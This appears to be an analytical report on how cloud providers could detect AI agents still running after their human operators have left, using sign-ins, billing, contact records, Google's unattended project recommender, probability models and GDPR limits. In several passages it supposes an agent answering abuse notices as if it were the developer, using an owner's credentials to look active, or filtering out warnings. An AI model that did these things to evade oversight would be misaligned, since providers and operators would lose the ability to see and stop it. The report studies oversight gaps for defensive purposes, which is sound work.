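Many customers who are still present never contact support, because their machines work and their bills look right. On AWS, technical support comes only with a paid plan, so the developer in the example could probably ask only about the account and its charges. Google Cloud gives every customer free billing support, according to its *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*, but a customer with a correct bill has no reason to use it.

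The subject of a support case can indicate whether the person who opened it knows the workload. A question about why the agent's machine is running out of memory probably comes from somebody who does, while a question about an unfamiliar charge suggests somebody who doesn't. Google Cloud has a form for people who find its charges on their card but have no Cloud account. Somebody who fills it in is easy to reach but may not know what is running or how to stop it.

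Software can open support cases too. AWS, Microsoft and Google offer programming interfaces for this, which companies use to connect their own ticket systems. A monitoring program could report a failed machine without anyone deciding to. Opening a support case is on Tetelman's list of exceptions, so AWS's audit log records it, but the entry alone wouldn't show whether a person wrote the case. The conversation that follows is better evidence of a person, unless an AI agent is handling the customer's side.

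### Contact details and new terms

AWS says it sends mail to the root user's address and to up to three alternate contacts, for billing, operations and security. Google Cloud's *Essential Contacts overview* lists six categories of notice, including suspensions, that a customer can direct to different people. Most customers probably fill in these details once and forget about them.

A recent change to the contacts may not have been made by a person either. AWS lets customers update alternate contacts from the command line or a program, and lets the administrators of a group of accounts update them for every member account (AWS, 2021). AWS has also explained how to manage them with Terraform, so an automated pipeline could make the change. In a large company, a central administrator may correct a billing address without knowing that the workload exists.

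Mail that bounces is more informative, because it shows that one route to the customer has failed. Google Cloud's *Essential Contacts V1 API* defines an "invalid" state that a contact may enter if Google finds the address unreachable. A "valid" state is much weaker evidence, since every new contact starts that way. Mail can also bounce for innocent reasons, such as a typing error or a change to a company's name and email addresses.

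The lack of a bounce doesn't show that anyone is reading the mail. A personal mailbox usually keeps accepting mail long after its owner has stopped checking it. For companies, AWS's *ACCT.01 Set account-level contacts to valid email distribution lists* recommends mailing lists instead of individual addresses, so that the account stays reachable as staff come and go. But with a list, the operator can leave without causing a bounce, and the remaining people on it may each assume that somebody else is dealing with the message.

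Acceptance of new contract terms leaves no evidence that a person was present. According to its *What's Changed*, AWS changed its customer agreement eight times between February 2025 and June 2026, and customers accepted each change by continuing to use the services. If an agent had kept running throughout, its absent developer would have been treated as accepting all eight.

### Payments that need nobody

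A successful payment shows that the card works. Providers charge it automatically, and the number of charges can depend on how much the workload spends. Google Cloud gives the example of a customer with a €500 threshold who runs up €1,675 in a month. Google charges the card €500 three times, then charges the remaining €175 on the first of the next month. A busier agent would produce more payments without any more human attention.

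The obvious interruption is the card's expiry. If cards are valid for four years and the developer's was at a random point in that period on day 0, it would have about a 6% chance of expiring within 90 days (90 ÷ 1,461) and would expire after two years on average. Until then, the billing record would look the same whether or not the developer was there.

Payments can also outlast the card. Visa runs a service called Account Updater that passes new card details from banks to businesses. It works as follows:

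1. A bank replaces a customer's card and sends Visa the new number and expiry date.
2. A business that keeps the old details asks Visa for the latest ones before it charges the card.
3. Visa returns any update, and the business charges the new card.

Updater services can refresh saved card details without the cardholder doing anything. GoDaddy, a web hosting company, says in *About credit card Account Updater programs* that it uses Visa's service and a similar one from Mastercard. In a clause of Microsoft's standard customer agreement, reproduced by Law Insider, customers agree that Microsoft may use card information from the bank or payment network. This would allow Microsoft to use such a service but doesn't show that it does.

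Automatic updates from card networks evidently don't reach every provider for every card. AWS lists an expired card as one reason for a declined payment, and Microsoft tells the account administrator to sign in and enter the new expiration date when a bank renews a card under the same number. Anyone using a card update as evidence of an operator would need to know whether a person entered it or the card network supplied it, which the provider's billing system presumably records.

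Other arrangements postpone the problem further. AWS introduced backup payment methods, which it charges automatically if the main one fails (AWS, 2025), and let European customers pay in advance and have the balance cover their invoices (AWS, 2025). DigitalOcean, a smaller provider, also tries a customer's other cards before it emails the owner (DigitalOcean, *Late Payments*). A careful operator who set up a backup card could therefore leave behind an account whose bills are paid for longer than a careless operator's.

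Visa also uses its service to tell businesses when a card account has closed, and sometimes to advise them to contact the cardholder. A closed account suggests a change in the customer's life, but the customer is much more likely to have changed banks than to have died or abandoned a server.

### When a missed notice means more

When a payment fails, the provider has a reason to ask the customer to act. Microsoft's *Resolve past due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription* describes notifying the customer by email and by a red banner in the Azure console. If the customer pays by card, only the account administrator can settle the balance in the console. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot threshold billing* describes an earlier check, in which Microsoft asks the bank whether the card can cover the charges so far. The customer hears about this check only if the bank refuses, in which case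 Microsoft asks for a new payment method before it disables the account.

Leaving a warning that service will stop unanswered is stronger evidence of absence than ordinary silence, because a present operator who needs the workload has a strong reason to respond. Suppose 5% of present customers contact support in any 90 days and absent ones never do. Not contacting support for 90 days would then be only about 1.05 times as common among absent customers as among present ones (100% ÷ 95%). Now suppose 10% of present customers leave a month of warnings unanswered, compared with 95% of absent ones, which makes this 9.5 times as common among the absent. These percentages are invented, but the real ones probably differ in the same direction.

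Several warnings over a long period are better than one with a short deadline. According to Wasabi's *Pay-Go Delinquency Timing*, when an invoice is unpaid, the storage company retries the card on days 12 and 25, emails the customer each time, and sends further warnings as it restricts the account over the following two months. A customer on a three-week holiday could miss the first few messages but would probably see the later ones.

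Customers have much less time to answer abuse notices, which tell them that someone has reported one of their machines, for example for attacking other computers. AWS and Cloudflare both ask for a reply within 24 hours, and AWS says it may block resources or suspend the account if the customer doesn't reply by then. A lone developer could easily miss that deadline over a weekend. AWS will sometimes allow more time if the customer asks, and asking is a sign that someone has read the notice.

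A good reply to an abuse notice is probably the best evidence that contact records can provide. AWS asks the customer to explain what they did to stop the problem from happening again, which usually requires knowing what the machine does and being able to change it. A finance officer could replace a payment card without that knowledge or access. An agent that has started to misbehave is more likely to attract complaints, so notices also tend to arrive when this evidence matters most. But if an agent draws no complaints, the provider may never have a reason to send a notice.

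A customer responds to a retirement notice by changing the workload and doesn't have to write back. AWS normally gives at least 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important function that a customer uses. If the workload breaks on the announced date and nobody repairs it, that is some evidence that no operator is present. Notices about single machines on failing hardware are easier to satisfy by accident. On AWS, stopping a machine and starting it again normally moves it to different hardware, so a nightly job that did this would satisfy a notice that nobody had read.

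### Present customers who miss notices

A notice may have gone to the wrong person. AWS warns that without a security contact, its alerts go to the root user's address, which the customer's security team might not monitor. AWS's contract treats an email as received when AWS sends it, even if it never arrives, so receipt under the contract doesn't show that anyone saw the message.

Customers may also try to respond and fail. In *Billing Account Suspended*, a post on Google's forum, a customer with an expired card and a debt of $403.81 offered to pay at once. Google had confirmed that the payment method was verified, but the customer reported that the suspension still prevented them from adding a new one. The support record showed that someone was trying to fix both problems, whereas the billing record alone would have shown only the expired card and the unpaid debt.

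Some operators who no longer want a workload let the account lapse on purpose, perhaps because ignoring the bills is easier than signing in to delete everything. The provider would see the same failed payments and unanswered emails as if the operator had disappeared, although the operator is still reachable.

Sometimes no one replies to notices because the operator really has abandoned the account. A commenter on AWS's advice about suspended accounts had started several services while studying for an AWS exam, then stopped studying and forgot to shut them down. AWS suspended the account over the unpaid bill. When the person came back a few years later, they could no longer remember how to sign in.

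### Replies that an AI agent could write

An automatic "out of office" message shows only that a mailbox works. Until recently, a relevant answer to a specific question was good evidence that a person had written it, but AI agents can now read and write email. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had their own email accounts.

Suppose the developer in the example had given the agent access to the inbox that receives AWS's notices. If AWS reported that one of the machines was sending spam, the agent could find the responsible program, stop it and write a clear account of what it had done. Its answer might be better than the developer's, since the agent runs on the machine and can read the logs. AWS would then receive a prompt, accurate reply even though no human was operating the account.

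Replies are therefore weaker evidence of presence than they used to be, especially when they concern technical details that the agent can look up. An agent has more difficulty meeting requests for things outside the workload. Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information* says that Google occasionally asks for government photo ID and a copy of the card or bank statement after suspicious billing activity. But Google accepts scanned copies, so an agent with access to the developer's files might send those. Asking the customer to sign in with a physical security key would be a better test, if the customer has one.

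An unanswered notice is still useful evidence. If an agent was supposed to handle the inbox, the lack of a reply suggests that neither the agent nor a person is dealing with it. But the agent may have filtered out a warning that a present operator would have wanted to see.

### The example account when the card expires

Suppose the developer's AWS account has only one card on file, which expires 18 months after day 0. AWS charges the card every month until then. The developer opens no support cases and changes no contact details, but the same is true of many customers who are still present. Unless the agent attracts an abuse complaint, the card's expiry may be the first event that gives AWS a reason to expect a response from the developer.

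It arrives more than a year after the day 0 sign-in left the event history. Even then, it may have no effect. If AWS receives the new card details automatically, payments will continue for the life of the next card.

If the payment fails, AWS emails the developer. A developer who still manages the machines with the laptop key has a good reason to enter a new card within a few days. One who no longer manages them might ignore the emails, or never see them if someone else now uses that address. An agent with access to the inbox could ask AWS for more time, but the debt would remain unless the agent also had a way to pay.

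## How the signals are combined into a judgement of absence

A missing sign-in, an old last-used date and an unanswered email can each have an innocent explanation, so a provider would have to weigh them together to judge whether an operator had gone. Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* describes a tool that already does this in a limited way, by looking for forgotten *projects*, the containers in which customers keep their machines, storage and permissions. The tool is the closest thing to a working detector of active workloads that have no operator.

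### How Google's recommender works

The tool collects each project's daily averages for requests to Google's APIs, active service accounts, network traffic, running machines, database queries and storage. It also records which paid services the project used and which of its owners were active. By default it uses data from the past 30 days, and an organisation can extend this to up to a year.

An owner here is a person with the Owner role on the project, who may not be the person who pays for it. Google counts an owner as active if their user account is not disabled and Google has identified some activity under the project during the period. It doesn't say which kinds of activity count, so an agent that borrowed an owner's credentials might keep that owner "active". The check could also miss a human operator who is still present, because the engineer who runs the workload may have a lesser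 role and so not count as an owner.

The tool can make two recommendations:

| | Delete the project | Find a new owner |
|---|---|---|
| Usage in the past 30 days | Low | High |
| Further condition | No use of an OAuth token in the past 180 days | Every owner has been inactive on the project for 90 days or has left the company |
| What it mainly detects | An idle project | A busy project that may be unattended |

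Google calls projects with low usage "unattended", but low usage is weak evidence that no one is in charge. Only the second recommendation could find an absent operator.

Google separates low from high usage differently depending on the size of the organisation. If an organisation has more than 50 projects, the tool ranks them against each other and counts the bottom 10% as low. An organisation with 1,000 projects would therefore have about 100 low ones even if people needed them all. If it had abandoned 500, about 400 of those would still rank as high. The ranking could also misclassify the project of an AI agent that sends its prompts to another company's language model and barely uses Google's services. That project might fall in the bottom 10%, and the tool would then treat it as a candidate for deletion rather than for a new owner.

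In organisations with fewer than 50 projects, each project gets an absolute test. It is rated low only if it averages fewer than 100 requests a day to Google's interfaces, uses no service except logging, and scores zero on every other measure. A single running virtual machine prevents a low rating, so in a small organisation nearly every working project goes on to the check for active owners.

Google also gives each recommendation a priority, which it copies from the most serious security problem in the project. The priority therefore doesn't measure how sure Google is that nobody is in charge. A top priority probably means the project has a storage bucket open to the public.

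### What Google's customers reported

Melnyk and Inamov (2021) announced the tool in *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender*, after Google had tried a prototype on its own projects. They write that it identifies, with a high degree of confidence, projects that are probably abandoned, but they give no error rates. They admit that detection was hard because some projects are inactive by design, such as one that exists only to hold an authentication token. This may be why the rule for deletion includes a check on OAuth tokens.

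The best evidence comes from Decathlon, a French sporting goods retailer. Decathlon tested the tool, got approval from its head of information security, and then deleted 775 projects. Nobody complained. Veolia, a water and waste company, tested the tool on more than 3,000 projects and planned to send alerts to project owners, but Melnyk and Inamov don't report how many of the tool's recommendations were right.

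If every wrong deletion had produced a complaint, no complaints from 775 deletions would suggest an error rate below about 0.4% (at 95% confidence, roughly 3 ÷ 775). That estimate is probably too low, because someone who needs a project once a year might not notice its loss for months, and Decathlon may have removed doubtful cases during its testing.

The 775 deletions are evidence only about little-used projects. Melnyk and Inamov quote no customer on how well the tool finds busy projects whose owners have gone, so there is no public evidence on how often its recommendations about them are right.

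### What an organisation adds

Google's tool for finding absent owners works best for a company that keeps track of its staff. When an employee leaves, the company can disable their account, so the tool doesn't have to infer their absence from inactivity. The company also has someone who can check the project and name a new owner.

Nobody disables a lone developer's account when they lose interest, so the only signal left is the 90 days of inactivity. Google shows its recommendations to the project's owners and to the administrators of the organisation and the billing account, but here these would all be the same absent person.

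Microsoft relies even more heavily on staff records. Its *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) lists ten common problems with agents that customers build in Copilot Studio. One is the "orphaned" agent, whose owner has left the organisation or has a deactivated account. Such an agent may keep running and using data with nobody accountable for it. Microsoft supplies a ready-made search for agents whose owners' accounts are disabled. It has separate searches for dormant agents, including published ones dormant for 30 days, so it treats idle agents and ownerless agents as different problems.

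This search could find an agent as soon as the company disables its owner's account, without waiting 90 days. But it would never find an agent forgotten by an owner who still works at the company, such as someone who moved to another department two years ago, because the owner's account would still be active.

Microsoft's administration site shows how many agents have no owner, and a Microsoft rule transfers those agents to the previous owner's manager once an administrator has reviewed the list. The rule covers only agents made with Agent Builder, one of Microsoft's tools. Pentyala (2026) notes in *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* that the rule can't transfer an agent if the company's directory lists no manager for the previous owner. Even when the transfer works, the manager may not know what the agent does, so an agent with an owner on record may still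 be unattended.

For a lone customer, the nearest equivalent to a disabled staff account is a bounced email or a closed card account. Both usually have causes other than the customer's absence, so the provider mostly has to infer absence from the customer's silence.

### What 90 days of silence is worth

Google applies the same 90 days to every owner, although the significance of a gap in sign-ins depends on how often the person used to sign in. Shops have the same difficulty, because customers without a contract don't announce that they have stopped coming. *Counting Your Customers* (Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo, 1987) describes a model that calculates the chance that a customer is still active from the number and timing of their purchases. In theory, the model works equally well for an operator's sign-ins.

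Suppose that an operator who is present signs in at random moments, at an average rate λ, and may leave for good at any moment, at an average rate μ. The operator signed in once and has been silent for a time t since. Either the operator is still present and has not signed in again, or the operator left before signing in again. Below, exp(x) means e to the power x.

1. The operator is still present. The chance of not having left is exp(−μt), and the chance of not having signed in is exp(−λt). Multiplying them gives A = exp(−(λ+μ)t).
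2. The operator left at some earlier time s. They had to stay without signing in until s, and after that the silence was certain. The probability density for leaving at s after such a silence is μ exp(−μs) × exp(−λs). Integrating this from s = 0 to s = t gives B = (μ/(λ+μ)) × (1 − exp(−(λ+μ)t)).
3. The chance that the operator is still present, given the silence, is A ÷ (A + B). Dividing the top and bottom by A gives the formula:

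**P(still present) = 1 / (1 + (μ/(λ+μ)) × (exp((λ+μ)t) − 1))**

*A Note on Deriving the Pareto/NBD Model and Related Expressions* (Fader and Hardie, 2005) derives the same result from a customer's whole purchase history. The dates of the earlier purchases cancel out, so once λ and μ are known, only the time since the last purchase matters.

Now suppose that 20% of operators leave each year, which makes μ about 0.223 a year (−ln 0.8).

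| Usual sign-ins | Chance of still being present after 90 silent days | Silence after which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Once every 90 days | 91% | 256 days |
| Once every 30 days | 73% | 119 days |
| Once every 7 days | 0.06% | 38 days |

Without sign-in data, the chance of an operator still being present after 90 days would be about 95%. A provider can therefore infer very little from the silence of someone who signs in quarterly, but someone who usually signs in weekly has almost certainly stopped.

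The monthly figure is high because staying and being silent is a likelier explanation than leaving. A monthly visitor who is present has only about a 5% chance of staying silent for 90 days, but leaving is also unlikely. In the calculation above, A is 4.7% and B is 1.7%.

The 20% annual departure rate is an assumption, and providers don't seem to publish how often operators leave. If only 5% left each year, the monthly visitor's chance of still being present would rise from 73% to 92%. The weekly visitor's chance would still be only 0.3%. The formula is therefore sensitive to the departure rate in middling cases, where a provider would most want help.

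### Fixed limits and personal ones

The table suggests that a provider should set a different limit for each person, and some evidence from retail supports this. Holtrop and Wieringa (2020), in *Timing Customer Reactivation Initiatives*, studied an online seller of greeting cards that emailed customers after two months without a purchase. Its managers had picked two months because it seemed good. Holtrop and Wieringa classified customers as active or inactive after 76 weeks of purchases, then checked who bought something in the next 76 weeks. The best single cut-off for all customers was 13 months.

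A separate limit for each customer, equal to the customer's estimated average gap between purchases plus 4.9 standard deviations, worked better. The estimate is weighted towards the average for all customers when a customer has made few purchases, and relies more on the customer's own habits as purchases add up.

A provider may not need an elaborate model. Holtrop and Wieringa found that the simple rule, with its cut-off tuned to the data, was highly competitive with many of the models they tried. However, *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* found that models beat simple rules at several tasks, including identifying customers who would buy again.

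A provider could copy Holtrop and Wieringa's test by classifying its accounts using only the records up to some past date, then checking which operators came back over the following 18 months. This would produce the kind of error rate that Google has not published. The test wouldn't be perfect, because an operator who returns after a year may have neglected the workload for that whole year.

### Where the formula goes wrong

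The formula uses the rate at which the operator signed in, λ, and the time of their last sign-in. After 90 days without activity, AWS's default records no longer show how often the operator signed in, so only a provider with longer records of its own, or a customer who saved the logs, could estimate λ properly.

Even then, the average may be a poor guide, because cloud accounts tend to begin with a burst of work. Suppose a developer signs in 13 times in the first week to set everything up, then not at all for the next 83 days. The average is about once a week, so the formula would treat a further 90 days of silence as near-certain departure, though the developer may just have finished the setup. The textbook chapter *Customer-Base Analysis and Latent Attrition Models* cites similar research from retail, where a measure of how far purchases bunch together improved predictions for individual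 customers.

Regular habits have the opposite effect. The formula assumes that visits are randomly timed, so someone who checks a server on the first of every month and misses a check counts as no more overdue on the 20th than a person with no routine. Platzer and Reutterer (2016), in *Ticking Away the Moments*, added a measure of regularity to the model and found that even mildly regular timing improved predictions. The gain was greatest for customers who had bought very often but not recently. The formula probably understates how strongly a missed visit suggests absence when the operator has a fixed routine.

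Holidays and leave are harder to deal with. The formula gives a weekly visitor who takes two months of parental leave only a 4% chance of still being there at the end, because it has no state for somebody who is away temporarily, only for people who are present or gone for good. A provider could allow for public holidays by comparing the account with others in the same country, since sign-ins would fall across all of them at once, but one person's leave would still look like a departure. If nobody else can be reached about the workload, it may well be unattended for those two months.

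The assumed timing of departures makes little difference in the three example cases. In *“Counting Your Customers” the Easy Way*, Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005) proposed a simpler model in which customers leave only straight after a purchase. This suits the developer in the example, who signed in, changed a setting and lost interest. With an average of 20% still leaving each year, this model lowers the quarterly visitor's chance of still being present from 91% to 86%, and hardly changes the other two. For a whole customer base, however, Jerath, Fader and Hardie (2011) found in *New Perspectives on Customer “Death” Using a Generalization of the Pareto/NBD Model* that different assumptions about departure can lead to dramatically different estimates of how many customers have gone.

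The most serious problem is that an operator can stop signing in without leaving. A shop loses a customer who stops buying, whatever the reason, but an operator who stops using the console may have moved to the command line or a code repository and be doing more work than before. The formula gives the chance that someone still signs in, which equals the chance that they are still in charge only if they have no other way to work.

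### Signals that go quiet together

Checking several signals can give stronger evidence of absence than checking one. Suppose that 10% of present operators don't sign in for 90 days, 10% don't use their personal keys and 10% make no changes by hand, while absent operators never do any of the three. If the signals were independent, only one present operator in 1,000 would show none of them. Finding no signals would then be 1,000 times as likely for an absent operator as for a present one. This factor of 1,000 is called the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying it by the odds of absence estimated before seeing the evidence gives the odds afterwards.

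But the three signals are not independent. An operator who does everything through a deployment pipeline, or who is on long leave, is silent on all three. Suppose 5% of present operators are like this, and enough of the others are silent on each signal, independently, to bring its total to 10%. Then about 5% of present operators are silent on all three, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 20.

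Waiting longer doesn't help much either. If those 5% never use the account directly, their records look the same after a year as after 90 days, and the ratio stays near 20. The formula omits this case because it is based on the assumption that anyone who is present will eventually sign in.

A signal adds more to the judgement if it goes silent for different reasons than the other signals do. An operator who works only through a pipeline can still read email, so an unanswered warning about a failed payment would help distinguish that operator from one who has gone. It would help less with an operator on long leave, who might also miss the email.

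### Several operators

An account with several operators is unattended only when all of them have left. If two people each sign in monthly and have both been silent for 90 days, each has a 27% chance of having left. If they come and go independently, the chance that both have left is about 7%. Under the same assumption, the chance that at least one of five such people remains is about 99.9%.

That last figure is misleading. On the same assumptions, five monthly visitors would all be silent for 90 days in about one case in a million, so if a provider does see this, something has probably happened to all five at once. The company may have cancelled the project or closed down, but it may also have moved everybody to a new login system. Silence from a whole team is therefore strong evidence of a change, but a provider would need other evidence to identify it. New activity under an unfamiliar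 role at about the same date would point to a new login system.

Google's rule for busy projects avoids this arithmetic by requiring every owner to be inactive or gone. This is a sensible precaution, but in a large company one active owner with no connection to the workload, such as a central administrator, could prevent the recommendation for years.

### False alarms across millions of accounts

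How much to trust a flag also depends on how common unattended accounts are. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained this problem for software that looks for break-ins, using the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because there are so many healthy people that a 1% error rate produces far more false positives than true ones.

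The same thing would happen to a cloud provider. As an invented example, suppose it has 5 million busy accounts, of which one in 1,000 is unattended, and a test that catches 95% of the unattended accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Attended | 49,950 | 4,945,050 | 4,995,000 |
| Total | 54,700 | 4,945,300 | 5,000,000 |

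Only about 9% of the flagged accounts would be unattended. To make 90% of its flags correct, the provider would have to cut false alarms from one attended account in 100 to about one in 9,500. Even a rate of one in 100 may be optimistic, since iCSI had data from inside every machine and still wrongly classed about 10% of the machines in use as inactive.

The result depends heavily on the share of accounts that are unattended. If one in 20 were unattended, the same test would be right about 83% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured the real share, because Arrakis's counts of agents and the studies of comatose servers describe idleness, not whether accounts are unattended.

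The share is probably well below the rate at which people leave, because most people who leave a job or a project hand over their workloads or switch them off. Suppose that only one departing operator in ten leaves the workload running with nobody in charge, and that all present operators keep theirs running. For monthly visitors whose workloads are still running after 90 silent days, the formula's estimate of the chance that the operator is present then rises from 73% to about 96%. For weekly visitors, it is still under 1%. A running workload is still poor evidence that an operator is present, but it rules out the many people who dealt with their workloads before leaving.

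Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the provider does next. Emailing all 54,700 accounts to ask whether anyone is there would cost little and take most recipients a minute. Shutting the accounts down to stop 4,750 unattended workloads would do serious harm, because about 50,000 of them still have an operator.

### The example account

If the developer had used Google Cloud, Google's rules would come close to the right answer. With a single project, the test for small organisations would apply if Google extended it to customers without an organisation, and two running machines would count as high usage. The agent and the nightly job have their own identities, so they wouldn't make the developer look active. After 90 days the project would qualify for a recommendation to find a new owner, but the recommendation would appear in a console that the developer no longer opens. Microsoft's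 search would never find anything, because nobody has disabled the developer's account.

On AWS, the formula's result depends on the developer's earlier habits. If AWS's own records showed that the developer used to sign in about once a month, the chance that they were still there would be 73% on day 90 and 11% by day 180. If the developer also used to run commands with the laptop key every week, then after 90 days without any, that way of working has almost certainly ended, although the developer could still be working through the code repository.

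Then the card expires after 18 months, the payment fails, and a month of warnings goes unanswered. Using the ratio of 20 for the long silence and the earlier illustrative ratio of 9.5 for the warnings, the chance that the account is unattended would be:

| Share of busy accounts that are unattended | After the long silence | After the unanswered warnings as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 16% |
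| 1 in 100 | 17% | 66% |
| 1 in 20 | 51% | 91% |

The last column is probably too high, because multiplying the two ratios assumes that they are independent, and a long illness could explain both the silence and the missed emails. The developer has gone, but AWS would have to infer this from records that many present customers also leave. If only one busy account in 1,000 is unattended, about five out of six developers with records like these are still in charge of their machines. AWS would have good reason to try a phone number or another contact before treating the account as abandoned.

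## Privacy limits on using account data to look for absent operators

To judge whether an operator has gone, a provider would have to read customer records, draw inferences about a particular person, and perhaps share them with someone else. Contracts and privacy law limit each of these steps. The limits are strictest for what customers store in the cloud and looser for the records a provider needs to run the service.

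### Content and account records in the contracts

In its customer agreement, AWS defines a customer's content as whatever the customer or its users transfer to AWS for storage or processing, plus any results they compute from it. AWS promises not to access or use content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. In the example account, the agent's prompts, files and emails would be content. The contract therefore appears to bar AWS from reading them to learn whether the developer still gives the agent instructions, even though that might be the quickest way to find out.

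Sign-in times and records of key use are harder to classify. The agreement's second category, "Account Information", covers only what customers provide when they create or administer an account, such as names and billing details, while AWS records sign-in times itself. An older AWS agreement had a category called "Service Attributes", which AWS could process for billing and administration, for support, and to investigate fraud or abuse. The June 2026 agreement doesn't have this category.

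The main limits on these records therefore come from AWS's *Privacy Notice*, which covers personal information but not content. AWS lists authentication information, calls to its programming interfaces and "other logs" among the things it collects automatically. It also lists scrolling, clicks and mouse-overs on its pages. Researchers have used this kind of behaviour to distinguish browsing agents from people. AWS also collects information when customers open its emails or click on links in them, so it might be able to tell whether the developer ignored a warning or nobody opened it, although some email programs load messages automatically. AWS does not mention using any of this to look for agents or absent operators.

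Nearly all the signals in the earlier sections are what Google calls Service Data. Google's *cloud privacy notice* defines this as the personal information that Google collects or generates while providing and administering its cloud services, excluding the data that customers and partners supply for processing. It includes account details, payments, settings, authentication details, IP addresses and conversations with support staff.

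Microsoft uses more categories, with separate ones for data that customers store, data that its services generate, diagnostic data from installed software, and data from support cases. According to Microsoft's *Understand data lifecycle*, the personal data in the service-generated and diagnostic categories consists mostly of machine-generated numbers that can be linked to users. Records that use these numbers instead of names still fall under Microsoft's privacy commitments, which cover anyone who can be identified indirectly.

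| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer stores | Your Content | Customer Data | Customer Data |
| Sign-in times and similar records | Automatically collected information | Service Data | Mostly service-generated data |
| Purposes closest to a search for absent operators | Fraud and abuse prevention, recommendations, improvement | Security, recommendations, improvement | Security, troubleshooting |
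| Main obstacle in the terms | No specific one | No specific one, unless the customer has a special addendum | Ban on user profiling |
| Disclosure to others | When AWS believes it appropriate for listed reasons, including others' security | When Google believes in good faith that a listed reason makes it necessary | When the customer directs it, the contract provides for it or the law requires it |

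### Whether the stated purposes cover the search

None of the three companies lists searching for absent operators as a purpose in these terms, so a provider would have to fit the search under a broader purpose.

Fraud prevention is a poor justification for searching account data for absent operators, because an absent developer whose card still works is not defrauding anyone. Security is a better justification, because an account or agent that nobody watches poses risks. But security would be a weaker reason to search accounts with no sign of a problem than to investigate a machine that had started to attack others.

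Of Google's purposes for using Service Data, making recommendations best fits looking for absent operators. Google Cloud uses the data to suggest ways to secure an account, reduce charges or improve its configuration, and its unattended project recommender does much the same. That purpose covers advice to the customer, but it would be hard to extend it to telling another company that the customer had disappeared.

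Google also reserves the right to use algorithms to find patterns in Service Data and to combine that data with information from its other products. In principle, it could check whether a developer who had stopped opening the cloud console still used Gmail. Recent Gmail use would be excellent evidence that the developer was alive and reachable, but few customers would expect their cloud provider to check for it.

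Microsoft's terms are the most restrictive. In its Data Protection Addendum, Microsoft (2025) promises not to use customer data or personal data for user profiling unless the customer's documented instructions call for it. Even where European law doesn't apply, the addendum uses its definition of profiling, which covers automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including their behaviour. Scoring how likely a named administrator is to have left would probably count as profiling.

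A customer can still ask Microsoft for the analysis. When a company runs Microsoft's ready-made search for agents whose owners have left, it is instructing Microsoft to analyze data about its own staff. A lone developer is unlikely to give such an instruction before losing interest.

The addendum also lets Microsoft create aggregated, non-personal statistics from usage logs for purposes such as business modelling and product strategy. All three companies could therefore probably estimate how many busy accounts have had no human sign-in for a year, without identifying anybody. They would not know how many of those accounts were actually unattended, but the estimate would be better than the invented shares in the earlier calculations.

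The quoted Microsoft limits are from the April 2025 edition. Microsoft issued a new edition in November 2026 that may word them differently, but a subscription generally keeps the terms in force when the customer bought or renewed it. Google's notice has also changed since the April 2026 edition described here. ConductAtlas' *google cloud privacy*, an automated record of changes to the notice, lists a new section on Turkish law in October.

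### European law, step by step

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a provider that processes personal data through an establishment in the EU or offers services to people there. Britain has a similar law. Kim and colleagues avoided the question of how these laws apply to iCSI by collecting data only from US-owned machines, but a provider with European customers would have to answer it.

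The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. That clearly includes the time at which the developer signed in, and a conclusion that the developer has probably left. The record of when the agent last used its own key is less clear, since it describes what software did, but it becomes information about the developer once the provider compares it with the developer's inactivity. The GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, but a provider can't tell whether an inactive developer has died or just lost interest.

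A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, while a *processor* handles it on a controller's behalf. When a company stores its customers' addresses in the cloud, the company is normally the controller and the cloud provider is the processor. A provider that decides on its own to search sign-in records for absent operators becomes a controller for that search, even if its contract calls it a processor. AWS and Google describe their European subsidiaries as controllers of the personal information covered by their privacy notices. According to Microsoft's *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, Microsoft is a processor when it provides Azure and a controller for a limited set of its own business operations.

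A controller must collect data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, it has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards. Providers keep sign-in times for security, and using them to warn the developer about a neglected account is close to that purpose. Using them to tell an employer or the police that the developer has vanished is much less closely related to it.

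The most likely legal basis for checking whether an operator is still present is *legitimate interests*, which Google already relies on for both security and recommendations. The controller must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's interests and rights must not override it. Consent would be difficult to obtain from an operator who has already gone. The contract might support some checks, but a provider doesn't need to know whether anybody is watching its machines to rent them out.

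### Applying the legitimate-interests test

The first part is fairly easy to meet. The GDPR recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, and a provider also has an interest in not hosting agents that nobody can stop. The interests of third parties count too, including people a misbehaving agent might harm.

The test of necessity is harder to meet, because a provider could avoid analyzing anyone's habits by asking every customer once a year whether anyone is in charge, much as CERN does. The counterargument is that many customers ignore routine emails, so a provider that acted on silence alone would bother, or harm, far more people who were still present. Account records would let it focus on the customers least likely to be there. This is a reasonable argument for using a few dates from those records, but it does little to justify studying mouse movements or activity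 in Gmail.

Several things favour the provider in the final balance. It already holds the records, sign-in times reveal less than content does, and customers are used to warnings about unused credentials. A message could also save money for a developer who had forgotten an account.

However, the provider would be examining every customer to find the few accounts without an operator, and in the earlier invented example most of the accounts it flagged would still have one. Sign-in records can also reveal when people work, travel or take leave. If the provider guessed that a developer was ill, the guess could count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The provider does not need to guess why someone is absent, because the workload may be unattended whatever the reason.

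A search that used only a few dates and ended with a private message to the customer would probably pass the test. The case for a search is much weaker if the provider combines data from unrelated products or shares its conclusion with outsiders, and weaker still if it has no evidence that the workload is doing harm.

A provider that passed the test would still have to tell people about the processing and let them object to it. An objection would be some evidence that the developer was still there. The provider might also need a formal risk assessment, since it would be evaluating people systematically and on a large scale.

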